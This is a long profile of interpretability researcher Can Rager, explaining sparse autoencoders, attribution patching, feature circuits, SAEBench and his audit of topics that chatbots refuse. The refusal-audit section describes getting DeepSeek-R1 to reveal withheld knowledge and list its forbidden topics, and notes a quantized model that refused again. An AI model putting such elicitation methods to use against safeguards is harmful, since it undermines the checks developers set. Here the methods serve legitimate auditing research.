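# Can Rager: career and research on the inner workings of language models

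## From physics to interpretability research: education, programmes and positions

Can Rager is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. He has a degree in physics, entered the field through short training programmes in AI safety, and published his first interpretability work in 2023. He works mainly on language models. His best-known paper is probably *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), written with Samuel Marks and four others, which traces a model's behaviour to internal features that people can recognise. He has also worked on a method for listing the topics that chatbots refuse to discuss, and on SAEBench, a set of tests for one of the field's standard tools. In 2026 he co-authored papers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, about curved shapes in models' internal numbers.

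Rager did nearly all of this research in teams. He is usually listed as second author or later, so distinguishing the work he led from the work he joined takes some care.

### What interpretability researchers look at

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is the model's activation there. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the list and passes on the running sum, called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP layers, which consist of neurons, process each token separately and add the result. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

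A model's activations have no labels showing what they represent. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a plural noun. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so features mostly don't match neurons one to one. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more features to store than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions in the space of activations.

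A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. It rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction the SAE has learned, and each f is a number, zero or larger, for how strong that direction is in this activation. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Training pushes the SAE towards a small error and very few non-zero f's. This is a form of dictionary learning, the general method of finding a set of directions so that any activation can be built from a few of them. A researcher then reads the passages where a given f is high and tries to name what they share. The training objective doesn't reward directions for being meaningful to people, which is one reason the field needs separate tests of whether they are.

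Finding a feature shows that the model represents something, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does with activation patching. For example, they run the model on two sentences, one with "the key" as its subject and the other with "the keys". They then run the first sentence again with one internal value copied from the second run, and measure how far the model's prediction shifts from "is" to "are". If it shifts, the patched part matters for this behaviour. The parts that matter and the links between them form a circuit.

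Patching needs a separate run for every part, so the compute required grows quickly. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same effects. It multiplies the change in each internal value by the output's sensitivity to that value, and so covers the whole network with two forward passes and one backward pass. The drawback is that the estimate treats the network as if it were linear.

### Training programmes and a first paper

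MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, describes Rager in its profile as a physics graduate who "transitioned to language model interpretability through ARENA and AI Safety Camp". The profile doesn't include his university, the year of his degree or what he worked on at AI Safety Camp, where small teams take on research projects part-time.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineering Accelerator, is a fellowship that teaches software engineering, natural language processing, reinforcement learning and distributed computing. On his own page about *An adversarial example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Rager describes the work as his final ARENA project in 2023, done with James Dao, Yeu-Tong Lau and Jett Janiak. Rager, Lau and colleagues (2023) posted a first version online on 30 August. In the later paper of the same title, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) declared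 equal contributions and all gave their affiliation as "Independent". They also credited the spring 2023 cohort of MATS, without saying which of the four belonged to it.

Direct logit attribution is a shortcut for working out what a component does. It converts the component's output straight into logits, skipping every later layer. If the logit for "bottom" is higher than the logit for "top", the component seems to promote "bottom". The method assumes that whatever a component writes into the residual stream stays there until the end.

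Janiak and colleagues checked this assumption in GELU-4L, a four-layer model that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had trained on web text and Python code. They used the ratio a·b / ‖b‖² to measure how much of a component's output b remains in a later activation a. A value of 1 means it is all still there, 0 means it is gone, and a negative value means a points the other way. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed at about 1 through the second layer, then fell close to 0 in the third. Six of the eight attention heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of about 91% of the first-layer head's output over 300 samples of training text.

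That could have been coincidence, so the team subtracted the early head's output from what the six later heads read. The ratio after the third layer's heads then stayed at 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. The later heads were evidently reading the early head's output and cancelling it. The likely purpose is to free directions that are no longer needed for other uses, since many components share the residual stream, which has only 512 dimensions in this model.

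This is a problem for direct logit attribution. The team wrote four prompts whose most likely next word happened to align with the early head's output. One prompt described an object on either the top or the bottom of a cupboard, and direct logit attribution credited the head with promoting "bottom" over "top". When the team fed the head unrelated text instead, the credit hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the prompt. The scores of four other high-scoring heads changed greatly in the same test, as expected of heads that do use the prompt.

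The paper acknowledges that its evidence covers only one head in one small model. This one clear counterexample is enough for the paper's main purpose, which is to show that the shortcut can mislead, but it does not show how often this happens in larger models. The paper recommends averaging over varied prompts and checking the shortcut against activation patching.

### An outside collaborator at Northeastern

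Later in 2023, Rager, Aaquib Syed and Arthur Conmy released a paper on finding circuits with attribution patching. Rager cited it as his track record when he applied for funding on Manifund, a platform for funding research and charitable projects, and he received a $25,000 grant. The grant was a research stipend that he could also use to pay for computing and an office. He planned to work with David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University in Boston, and Samuel Marks, then a postdoctoral researcher in Bau's group, on whether circuits are easier to find and understand when they are made up of features rather than neurons.

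The project page lists several risks: Rager was "relatively new to research", Marks had a doctorate in mathematics but perhaps little engineering experience, Bau had many doctoral students and little time, and features might be hard to understand. The project produced *Sparse Feature Circuits*, released in March 2024, which the machine learning conference ICLR selected for an oral presentation in 2025.

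That paper is the best evidence of his formal status. It lists Marks and Aaron Mueller at Northeastern and Rager as "Independent". Together with the stipend, this makes him an outside collaborator with his own funding, and there is no sign that he was on Northeastern's staff or enrolled as a student.

He nevertheless collaborated with the group, and the Bau Lab's publication list includes four papers with him. Marks co-wrote all four. He was first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits* and last author of a 2024 paper that tested SAEs on models of board games. Mueller co-wrote three. He was last author of *Sparse Feature Circuits* and first author of *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field.

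The remaining paper, *NNsight and NDIF* (2025), describes shared research tools. Large models are hard to study because few academic groups own the hardware to run them, and commercial services usually return only text, not activations. NNsight lets researchers write code that reads and changes a model's internal values as it runs. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, runs such code remotely on large models. Bau directs NDIF, which has $9 million in funding from the US National Science Foundation. Rager is ninth of the paper's twenty authors, so he contributed to the work but didn't lead it.

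### MATS, independence and Goodfire

In the summer of 2024 Rager joined MATS, in a cohort of about 90 scholars and 40 mentors whose ten-week research phase took place in Berkeley. There he and Adam Karvonen started SAEBench with Neel Nanda and Decode Research, an organisation that builds interpretability tools. The SAEBench paper has fifteen authors, with Nanda last, the usual place for a senior researcher. When the team released SAEBench in December 2024, Rager described it on Bluesky as "co-led with Adam Karvonen". Karvonen was also first author of the board game paper, on which Rager was third.

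Rager's affiliation changed between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. *Priors in Time*, a November 2025 paper with Ekdeep Singh Lubana on features that change over the course of a text, still listed him as independent. In April 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) listed him at Goodfire alone. A month later, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) listed him at both Goodfire and University College London. He is one of three equal first authors on the *Manifold Steering* paper, and Lubana is one of the senior authors on both 2026 papers.

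The affiliation lines don't include a job title or show whether the London link is a doctorate, a post or a looser affiliation. Goodfire's research page, which lists work up to 11 June 2026, has no later entry with him as first-named author, and there is no public record of a later change of position. His MATS profile still describes him as independent, but the text probably dates from around the end of 2024, because it also describes him as "currently developing" SAEBench.

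### Public activity

Rager's public posts are mostly about research. In January 2025 he shared code from what he called "my intro workshop on activation steering" at 38C3, the Chaos Computer Club's congress in Hamburg in late December 2024. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The workshop was very likely *Hack your LLM*, held on the third day, which is the only programme entry that matches the subject, though it lists no speaker. Participants brought laptops and made Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, answer questions about Python code like a pirate. They looked for the "pirate" direction by comparing activations on contrasting pairs of prompts and by picking a feature from an existing SAE.

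In February 2025 he announced ARBOR, an open research community for studying how reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, work. The groups of Bau and of Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard computer scientist, started it, and anyone interested could join. Rager's early example of the work was a steering direction that made a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 reconsider its answer.

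Little is on record about Rager's views on policy. On 29 January 2025 he linked to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Rager's whole comment was "Addressing key concerns about AI competition." That may be approval or just a description of the essay, so it doesn't establish his position on export controls. He was more direct in a comment supporting another project on Manifund, where he wrote "Germany needs a stronger AI safety community", though this concerns the size of a research community more than any law.

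### Neurons, heads or directions

The survey that Rager wrote with Mueller and eleven others began as a manuscript in 2024 and appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. It covers a disagreement that runs through his whole career, about which parts of a network an explanation should describe. Rager and his coauthors criticize most studies for inventing their own evaluations and often never defining the basic unit they study, which makes their results hard to compare.

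Its proposal comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In a language model, the cause is a change in the input, the effect is a change in the output, and the mediator is whichever internal part the researcher chooses to intervene on. Patching a neuron, an attention head or an SAE feature is then the same experiment with a different mediator, and the paper goes on to discuss the drawbacks of each choice.

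A network's design fixes its neurons and attention heads, so a researcher can list them all and test each one without training a second network or doubting whether the unit exists. But Marks and colleagues object that such units are "polysemantic and difficult-to-interpret", so a researcher may correctly identify forty heads that matter and still learn little about what the model is doing. Another difficulty is that a head's output can disappear two layers later, as in GELU-4L.

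Learned directions come closer to concepts that people have words for, but researchers have to find them, and there is no finite list to search. A search that uses labelled examples can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. An SAE avoids that restriction, but its directions depend on how it was trained, and it always leaves part of the activation unexplained.

According to the survey, the right mediator depends on the purpose, which seems correct as far as it goes. Someone who wants to know roughly where in a model a behaviour arises may need nothing finer than heads. Someone who wants to remove a model's reliance on one concept while keeping a closely correlated one needs a unit that separates the two, so a head that handles both won't work. The survey also calls for new kinds of mediator, and the use of directions is itself disputed. Bhalla and colleagues point to growing evidence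 that many concepts lie along curved, low-dimensional shapes called manifolds. If they are right, a single direction may capture only part of such a concept.

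## Tracing behaviour to internal features and auditing refusals

However a researcher divides up a language model, it has too many units to patch one at a time, and far more links between them. Rager's first widely used contribution was a way to score all the links at once that took little compute. *Sparse Feature Circuits* then applied the same kind of score to SAE features. His later audit of chatbots' refusals instead works mostly from what the models write.

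### Scoring every link at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, started from an idea in Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* and applied it to edges. An edge is what one component's output contributes to the input of a later component. Each edge gets a score:

score = (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the edge's value on the original, "clean" input, and e′ is its value on an altered input. L is a measure of the output, such as how far the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's. The gradient ∂L/∂e measures how sensitive L is to the edge's value on the clean input. The method averages each edge's score over many pairs of inputs, ranks the edges by the absolute value of that average and keeps the top k as the circuit. The paper calls this edge attribution patching, or EAP.

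Scoring edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as ordinary attribution patching. One backward pass is enough because a component's input is the sum of the edges arriving at it, so all those edges share the same gradient.

The leading method was ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and four others had published earlier in 2023. It tries removing each edge in turn and leaves it out if the model's output hardly changes. Every trial requires another forward pass.

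Syed and colleagues compared EAP and ACDC on three tasks whose circuits had already been worked out by hand. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to finish a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it has to complete a span of years with a later year. In Docstring, it has to predict the next argument name in the description of a Python function. They scored each method by how well its ranking separated the edges in the hand-made circuit from the rest, using the area under a curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. EAP scored higher on two tasks and ACDC on the third.

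That ranking has not held up well. *PAHQ* (2025), which proposes a faster version of ACDC, ran both methods again on the same three tasks and got these AUC scores with task-specific output measures:

| Task | ACDC | EAP |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Docstring | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Greater-Than | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The word "outperforms" in the 2023 paper's title overstates the method's accuracy, though the method does save compute. The hand-made circuits used to judge accuracy are also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge.

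They also reported that EAP's estimates on the Docstring task matched the true patching effects poorly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. They therefore recommended using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to check the rest. This combination beat EAP alone on Docstring.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Rager and Syed proposed combining ACDC with attribution patching and built the first prototypes. Conmy advised scoring edges instead of components, and Syed was the first to find that this beat ACDC.

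### Where the estimate fails

For example, suppose the output is min(a, 1), which rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. On the clean input a = 3, and patching changes it to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the curve is flat at a = 3, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. A method that ranks parts by this estimate would discard a part with a large effect.

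The same curve can also produce an overestimate. If a goes from 0.5 to 3, the gradient at 0.5 is 1, so the estimated rise in the output is 2.5, but the actual rise is only 0.5. Syed and colleagues found curves of roughly this kind behind their worst Docstring errors. The cases they examined involved edges from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token and position before the first layer.

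Every score is zero if the output measure is KL divergence, which ACDC's developers had recommended. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions differ from the original ones. It is 0 before anything has changed and can never be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum, where all gradients are zero.

Integrated gradients, a technique from 2017, corrects the estimate by averaging the gradient along the path between the two values. In the first example, a moves from 3 to 0. The gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so the average is 1/3, and (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, the true effect. In practice, researchers sample a few points along the path. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses ten. With ten evenly spaced points starting at 0, four would fall where the gradient is 1, giving an estimate of −1.2, still far closer to the true effect than the uncorrected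 estimate of 0. This method requires more backward passes, and the calculation has to treat successive layers one after another.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested this correction on edges, under the name EAP-IG. It measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit works normally. On Greater-Than, small circuits from EAP-IG scored about 0.1 higher than those from plain EAP. On IOI, both versions levelled off at about 0.6, while activation patching, which is exact but slow, soon passed 0.8.

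Researchers still use these methods. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026) uses EAP-IG and ACDC to find the circuits it studies, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026) offers another correction for the linear estimate.

### Circuits made of features

EAP scores links between attention heads and MLP layers. Marks, Rager and colleagues wanted smaller parts with recognisable meanings, so they trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, an open 70-million-parameter model. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions.

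These SAEs left 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The team kept this remainder, the error term, as a node in the circuit alongside the features, so the split doesn't alter the model's output. If the features miss something important, an error node has a large effect.

To find a circuit, the team first runs the model on pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and records every feature and error term at every token. These are the possible nodes of the circuit. The team then uses integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect on the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and keeps the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold. It selects the edges with a similar estimate and a second threshold. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so the team used integrated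 gradients even though they are slower.

They measured faithfulness as a fraction:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m(M) is the full model's average score on the output measure. To get m(C), the team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, and for m(∅) they did the same to every node. A perfect circuit scores 1. To measure completeness, they applied the same formula to everything outside the circuit, which should ideally score 0 because nothing useful should be left there.

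The experiments tested subject-verb agreement in four constructions. The simplest was "The parents", and one of the harder ones was "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" despite the plural "managers" in between. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain even half of it. Removing only a few feature nodes was enough to eliminate the model's ability to do the task. Achieving the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds of them.

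The node counts make the features look slightly better than they are, because an error node counts as one node even though it contains everything an SAE failed to explain at that point. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The faithfulness scores also cover only layer 2 onward, because the earliest parts of the model mostly respond to particular words that may not recur in the test set.

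The team annotated an 86-node circuit for sentences like the one about the athlete. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect where the clause ends and carry the subject's number to that point. Much of the same circuit handles "The secretaries near the cars", so the model seems to treat the two constructions similarly. However, the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so it doesn't account for most of the behaviour.

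### Editing out a bias with SHIFT

In the paper's most practical experiment, the team trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier learned to rely on gender, which predicted the label perfectly because every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman. The labels therefore could not train it to ignore gender.

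SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, finds the circuit behind the classifier's decisions. A person then reviews the circuit's features and marks those irrelevant to the task, and the method switches them off. In this case the circuit had 67 features, and the team judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

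The team then tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Best 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
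| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies text by its closeness to a list of concepts, did less well. The version of SHIFT that removed neurons did much worse, even though the team chose them using the balanced data. When the team used that data to choose 55 features instead, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately was 62.9%, lower than with the features people picked by inspecting them.

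This is good evidence that at least some SAE features are useful for more than description. It is weaker evidence that SHIFT works "without knowing what those signals are in advance", because the people who judged the features had designed the experiment around gender, which is easy to recognise. A subtler bias in a larger model with thousands of relevant features would be a harder test.

### Thousands of circuits without a chosen question

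In both experiments, a person chose which behaviour to study. The team also tried to automate this choice by clustering passages of ordinary text according to Pythia-70M's internal activity and gradients as it predicted the next token. Running the circuit search on each cluster produced thousands of circuits.

Some behaviours were more complicated than they appeared from their clusters. In one cluster, the model continues sequences. For example, it predicts "4" when "A" appears again after an earlier "A3". Its circuit for this combines general features for "the next item" with narrow ones that detect the repeated pattern. In another cluster, the model predicts "to", and the circuit has one mechanism for "to" after words that take an infinitive and another for "to" after an object.

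The paper calls the evaluation of these clusters and circuits "an important open problem". Nobody had checked most of them, so the figure of thousands shows how far the search can run unattended but is little evidence of how much of the model anyone understood.

### The case for ordinary neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the comparison of 100 features with 1,500 neurons, which had looked like a strong argument for SAEs, had used the wrong neurons.

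An MLP layer expands its input into a large set of values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and mixes the results back down to the original size. Earlier comparisons had treated the outputs of the mixing step as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the values before mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that holds the nonlinear steps fixed for a given input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. On the same agreement benchmark, now run on Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons thus performed as well as SAE features, without requiring an extra trained network or an error term.

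This removes the main numerical argument in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for preferring features to neurons, but leaves the procedure intact. Arora and colleagues used the same benchmark and tests and built on the same code, but they worked with much newer models. They suggest that changes in MLP design may have made neurons sparser, so the gap between features and neurons in Pythia-70M could be partly real.

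SHIFT is harder to judge because it needs units that a person can interpret, and a small circuit isn't necessarily interpretable. Marks, Rager and colleagues gave up on a neuron version after finding almost none of the neurons interpretable, but a fair comparison would have to repeat the attempt with the values before the mixing. Arora and colleagues have some encouraging examples. They traced 257 neurons to see how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of 50 questions of this type. But they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

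### What DeepSeek would not discuss

All of this work starts from a behaviour that somebody has noticed, or that at least shows up in ordinary text. Rager next asked how to find behaviours that users might never come across. He began working on this with Bau in late January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, R1 replied that it didn't know how to approach the question and suggested talking about maths or coding. In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) showed that it could describe the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law and the killings. They also got it to list subjects it was supposed to avoid. Its list in English named specific subjects, including Falun Gong and independence for Tibet and Taiwan, while its list in Chinese was broader and covered any misconduct by the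 government or the Communist Party.

A model can make up a list like that, and according to the post, it was not yet clear how the lists related to the model's behaviour. The post's conclusion goes further, describing the newest models as "able to pursue complex hidden goals". The evidence shows a model refusing to share things it knows, and training it to refuse would be enough to explain that.

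The post is also Rager's clearest public argument on AI policy. He and Bau praise DeepSeek for releasing a model that outsiders can examine, and say people should demand the same transparency from all developers, whatever their country.

### Testing the audit on a known answer

The full study, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), followed in May, with Rager as first author. It defines "refusal discovery" as finding every topic that a model refuses to discuss, without access to its training data. The method gets a model to name sensitive topics, uses those to find more, and separately checks whether the model refuses them. A topic counts only if at least half of the test requests about it fail. This addresses the main weakness of the January post, since a made-up topic should not pass the check.

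To find out how much the method misses, they tested it on Tulu-3-8B, whose forbidden topics were already known because its developers had published its safety training data. The data covers 36 topics. The abstract reports that the method found 31 of them, but the category breakdown adds up to 30, which also fits the reported recall of 0.83. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts.

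Both approaches found every topic in the categories for harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. The six topics that both missed are ones few people would call forbidden, such as requests that treat the model as human by asking it to share a dream. Rager and colleagues note that the method can only find what a model can put into words, and a model may consistently decline something without classing it as off limits.

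The results from the larger models are a stronger argument for the method. DeepSeek-R1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude-Haiku-3.5 all refused to help with fraud, human trafficking and weapons, but only the DeepSeek model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests, censorship and the Chinese political system. Asking it directly for its forbidden topics did not reveal this pattern. It was also stricter than the other two on some non-political subjects, such as academic dishonesty and workplace issues.

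DeepSeek-R1-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with further training, so the political refusals very probably come from that training. The audit can't show whether they reflect a deliberate rule or something the model picked up from its training examples.

Rager and colleagues also noticed that the DeepSeek model often skipped its reasoning before refusing. In a balanced set of 300 responses, this happened in 96% of refusals. But the model also skipped its reasoning before short, harmless answers and before longer ones that followed the Communist Party's positions, so only 60% of the responses with skipped reasoning were refusals. Skipped reasoning is a useful warning sign of refusal, but rarely causes it by itself. When the team forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused three, including one about types of tea.

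The paper bases its claim of a stronger causal effect on the scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of the answer. The difference between these scores was on average 3.43 times as large when the reasoning was missing. A larger difference indicates more refusal only if "Sorry" scored higher to begin with, which seems unlikely for questions the model normally answers.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, distinguishes outright refusal from "soft censorship", in which a model answers but leaves out or plays down important facts. An audit of refusals would miss soft censorship. The audit method is also limited by access, because it depends on a feature that Anthropic's programming interface offered at the time but OpenAI's and Google's didn't.

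The most surprising result concerned R1-1776, a version of the DeepSeek model that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove political censorship. Perplexity had tested it on a fixed set of questions and found no censorship, and the audit found none in the full-precision model either. But a version compressed to 8-bit numbers, a common way to cut running costs, refused questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full-precision model answered. One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that the company was serving the compressed version to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

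## Testing whether sparse autoencoders work

Rager and colleagues could test their refusal audit on Tulu-3-8B because its developers had published the data behind its forbidden topics. SAEs are harder to check because nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, and without one it's impossible to count how many an SAE has found.

Researchers instead judged SAEs mainly by two numbers that are easy to compute. One is sparsity, or L0, the average number of features that are active at once. The other is how well the SAE's rebuilt activations can replace the real ones, which a common formula expresses as:

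loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the model's normal error in predicting the next token, H_SAE is its error with the rebuilt activations, and H₀ is its error with the activations set to zero. If these are 3, 3.2 and 10, the SAE recovers 6.8/7, or about 97%, of the loss.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score very well on both sparsity and reconstruction even when its features are useless. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with only one feature active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly while explaining nothing, by keeping a separate feature for each activation, like a lookup table.

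In December 2024 Rager wrote that the field had relied on "imperfect proxy metrics", easily computed scores that stand in for whether an SAE is useful. By then he had worked on two alternatives.

### Chess and Othello as an answer key

The first alternative was to study models whose features are partly known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The training data listed only moves, but earlier researchers had used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, to read the position of the pieces from the models' activations. A good SAE should therefore have features for facts like "there is a knight on f3".

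The team trained over 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways, both based on F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a feature is active in some positions. Precision is the share of those positions that really have a knight on f3, and recall is the share of all positions with a knight on f3 in which the feature is active. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6:

F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72

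To calculate coverage, the team found the feature that best detects each fact about the board, as measured by F1 score, and averaged these scores over all the facts. A coverage of 1 would mean that every fact has a feature that detects it perfectly.

Board reconstruction scores features in combination. The team used 1,000 games to find features that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of its features was active, and calculated the F1 score of the whole predicted board. A feature for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" helps reconstruction but hurts coverage, because it misses most positions with only one of the two.

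The table shows the best scores for locating pieces.

| Score | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs evidently captured something the models had learned, since the same method captured almost nothing in a model with random weights. But they missed information the probes could detect, although the probes had the advantage of labels. An appendix gives lower figures for the best chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

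Scores for strategic facts need to be compared with those from an untrained model. The best feature for whether a player still has a queen scored 0.96, but an SAE on the untrained chess model reached 0.93. Such facts correlate with the move number and with symbols in the transcript. Forks, where one piece attacks two others, are harder to guess from these cues. Coverage for them was 0.38, against 0.07 for the untrained model.

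The paper also introduced p-annealing, a new way to train SAEs. Ideally, training would penalise the number of active features, but a count has no useful gradient. The standard method instead penalises the sum of their strengths, which also makes every feature weaker than it should be. With p-annealing, the penalty is the sum of fᵖ, where f is a feature's strength and p falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1, a feature of strength 4 is penalised 16 times as much as one of strength 0.25. At p = 0.2, it is penalised only 1.7 times as much, so the penalty is closer to a simple count. Training starts at p = 1 because starting with a low p tends to leave it stuck in a poor solution.

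Benjamin Wright, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Samuel Marks proposed p-annealing. SAEs trained with it matched the coverage of Gated SAEs, a design that needs 50% more compute per forward pass, although Gated SAEs sometimes recovered more of the loss. The old metrics also showed no difference between SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features, while the larger SAEs scored higher on the new metrics. Rager helped design the two scores and choose the facts about the board.

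The researchers chose those facts, so an SAE's score doesn't rise when it finds a concept that the model uses and people don't. The scores also can't be computed for ordinary text, which has no board to check against.

### Turning SHIFT into a score

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on ordinary text using SHIFT, the method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* in which a person removes gender-related features from a classifier of professions. If an SAE represents gender and profession with separate features, removing the gender features should make the classifier better at recognising professions.

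To automate this, they ranked features by their estimated effect on the classifier and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge which of the top ones were irrelevant to the task. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing those features achieves:

score = (A_removed − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

Each A is an accuracy on balanced data, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 85% and A_ideal is 95%, the score is 25/35, or 0.71.

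They also tried a version of the test without the judge. This version removes the features that matter most to a second classifier trained to recognise gender. Scores with and without the judge's filtering correlated at 0.81, so the version without the judge, which takes seconds, could largely replace the slower and more expensive one. It became the spurious correlation removal (SCR) test in SAEBench.

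In the larger of their two models, Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifiers relied mostly on profession, not gender. The team therefore had to reverse the test, removing profession to improve the recognition of gender. The reversed test is fine for comparing SAEs, but it no longer resembles the practical problem SHIFT was meant to solve.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only texts sorted into several classes, such as biographies of dentists, architects and attorneys, whereas SCR needs data in which two labels are correlated. The team trains a probe for each class, removes the features most important to one probe, and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. The score is the average loss in the targeted probe minus the average loss in the others. If the dentist probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 3, the score is 0.17.

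An early sign of a problem with TPP was that, without the judge, an SAE with random weights scored relatively well. The team attributed the score to the random SAE's roughly 9,000 active features, far more than any useful SAE has, and recommended using both tests only as part of a broader set.

### Eight tests and over 200 SAEs

SAEBench is that broader set. Rager and Karvonen trained its SAEs and implemented SCR, TPP and RAVEL. The eight evaluations are:

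| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's rebuilt activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and use the description to predict where it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to recognise a known concept, such as the language of a text |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature stays off because a more specific one has taken its place |
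| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan, as far as the model is concerned, while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| SCR | Whether removing a few features rids a classifier of a misleading cue |
| TPP | Whether removing one class's features leaves other classes unaffected |

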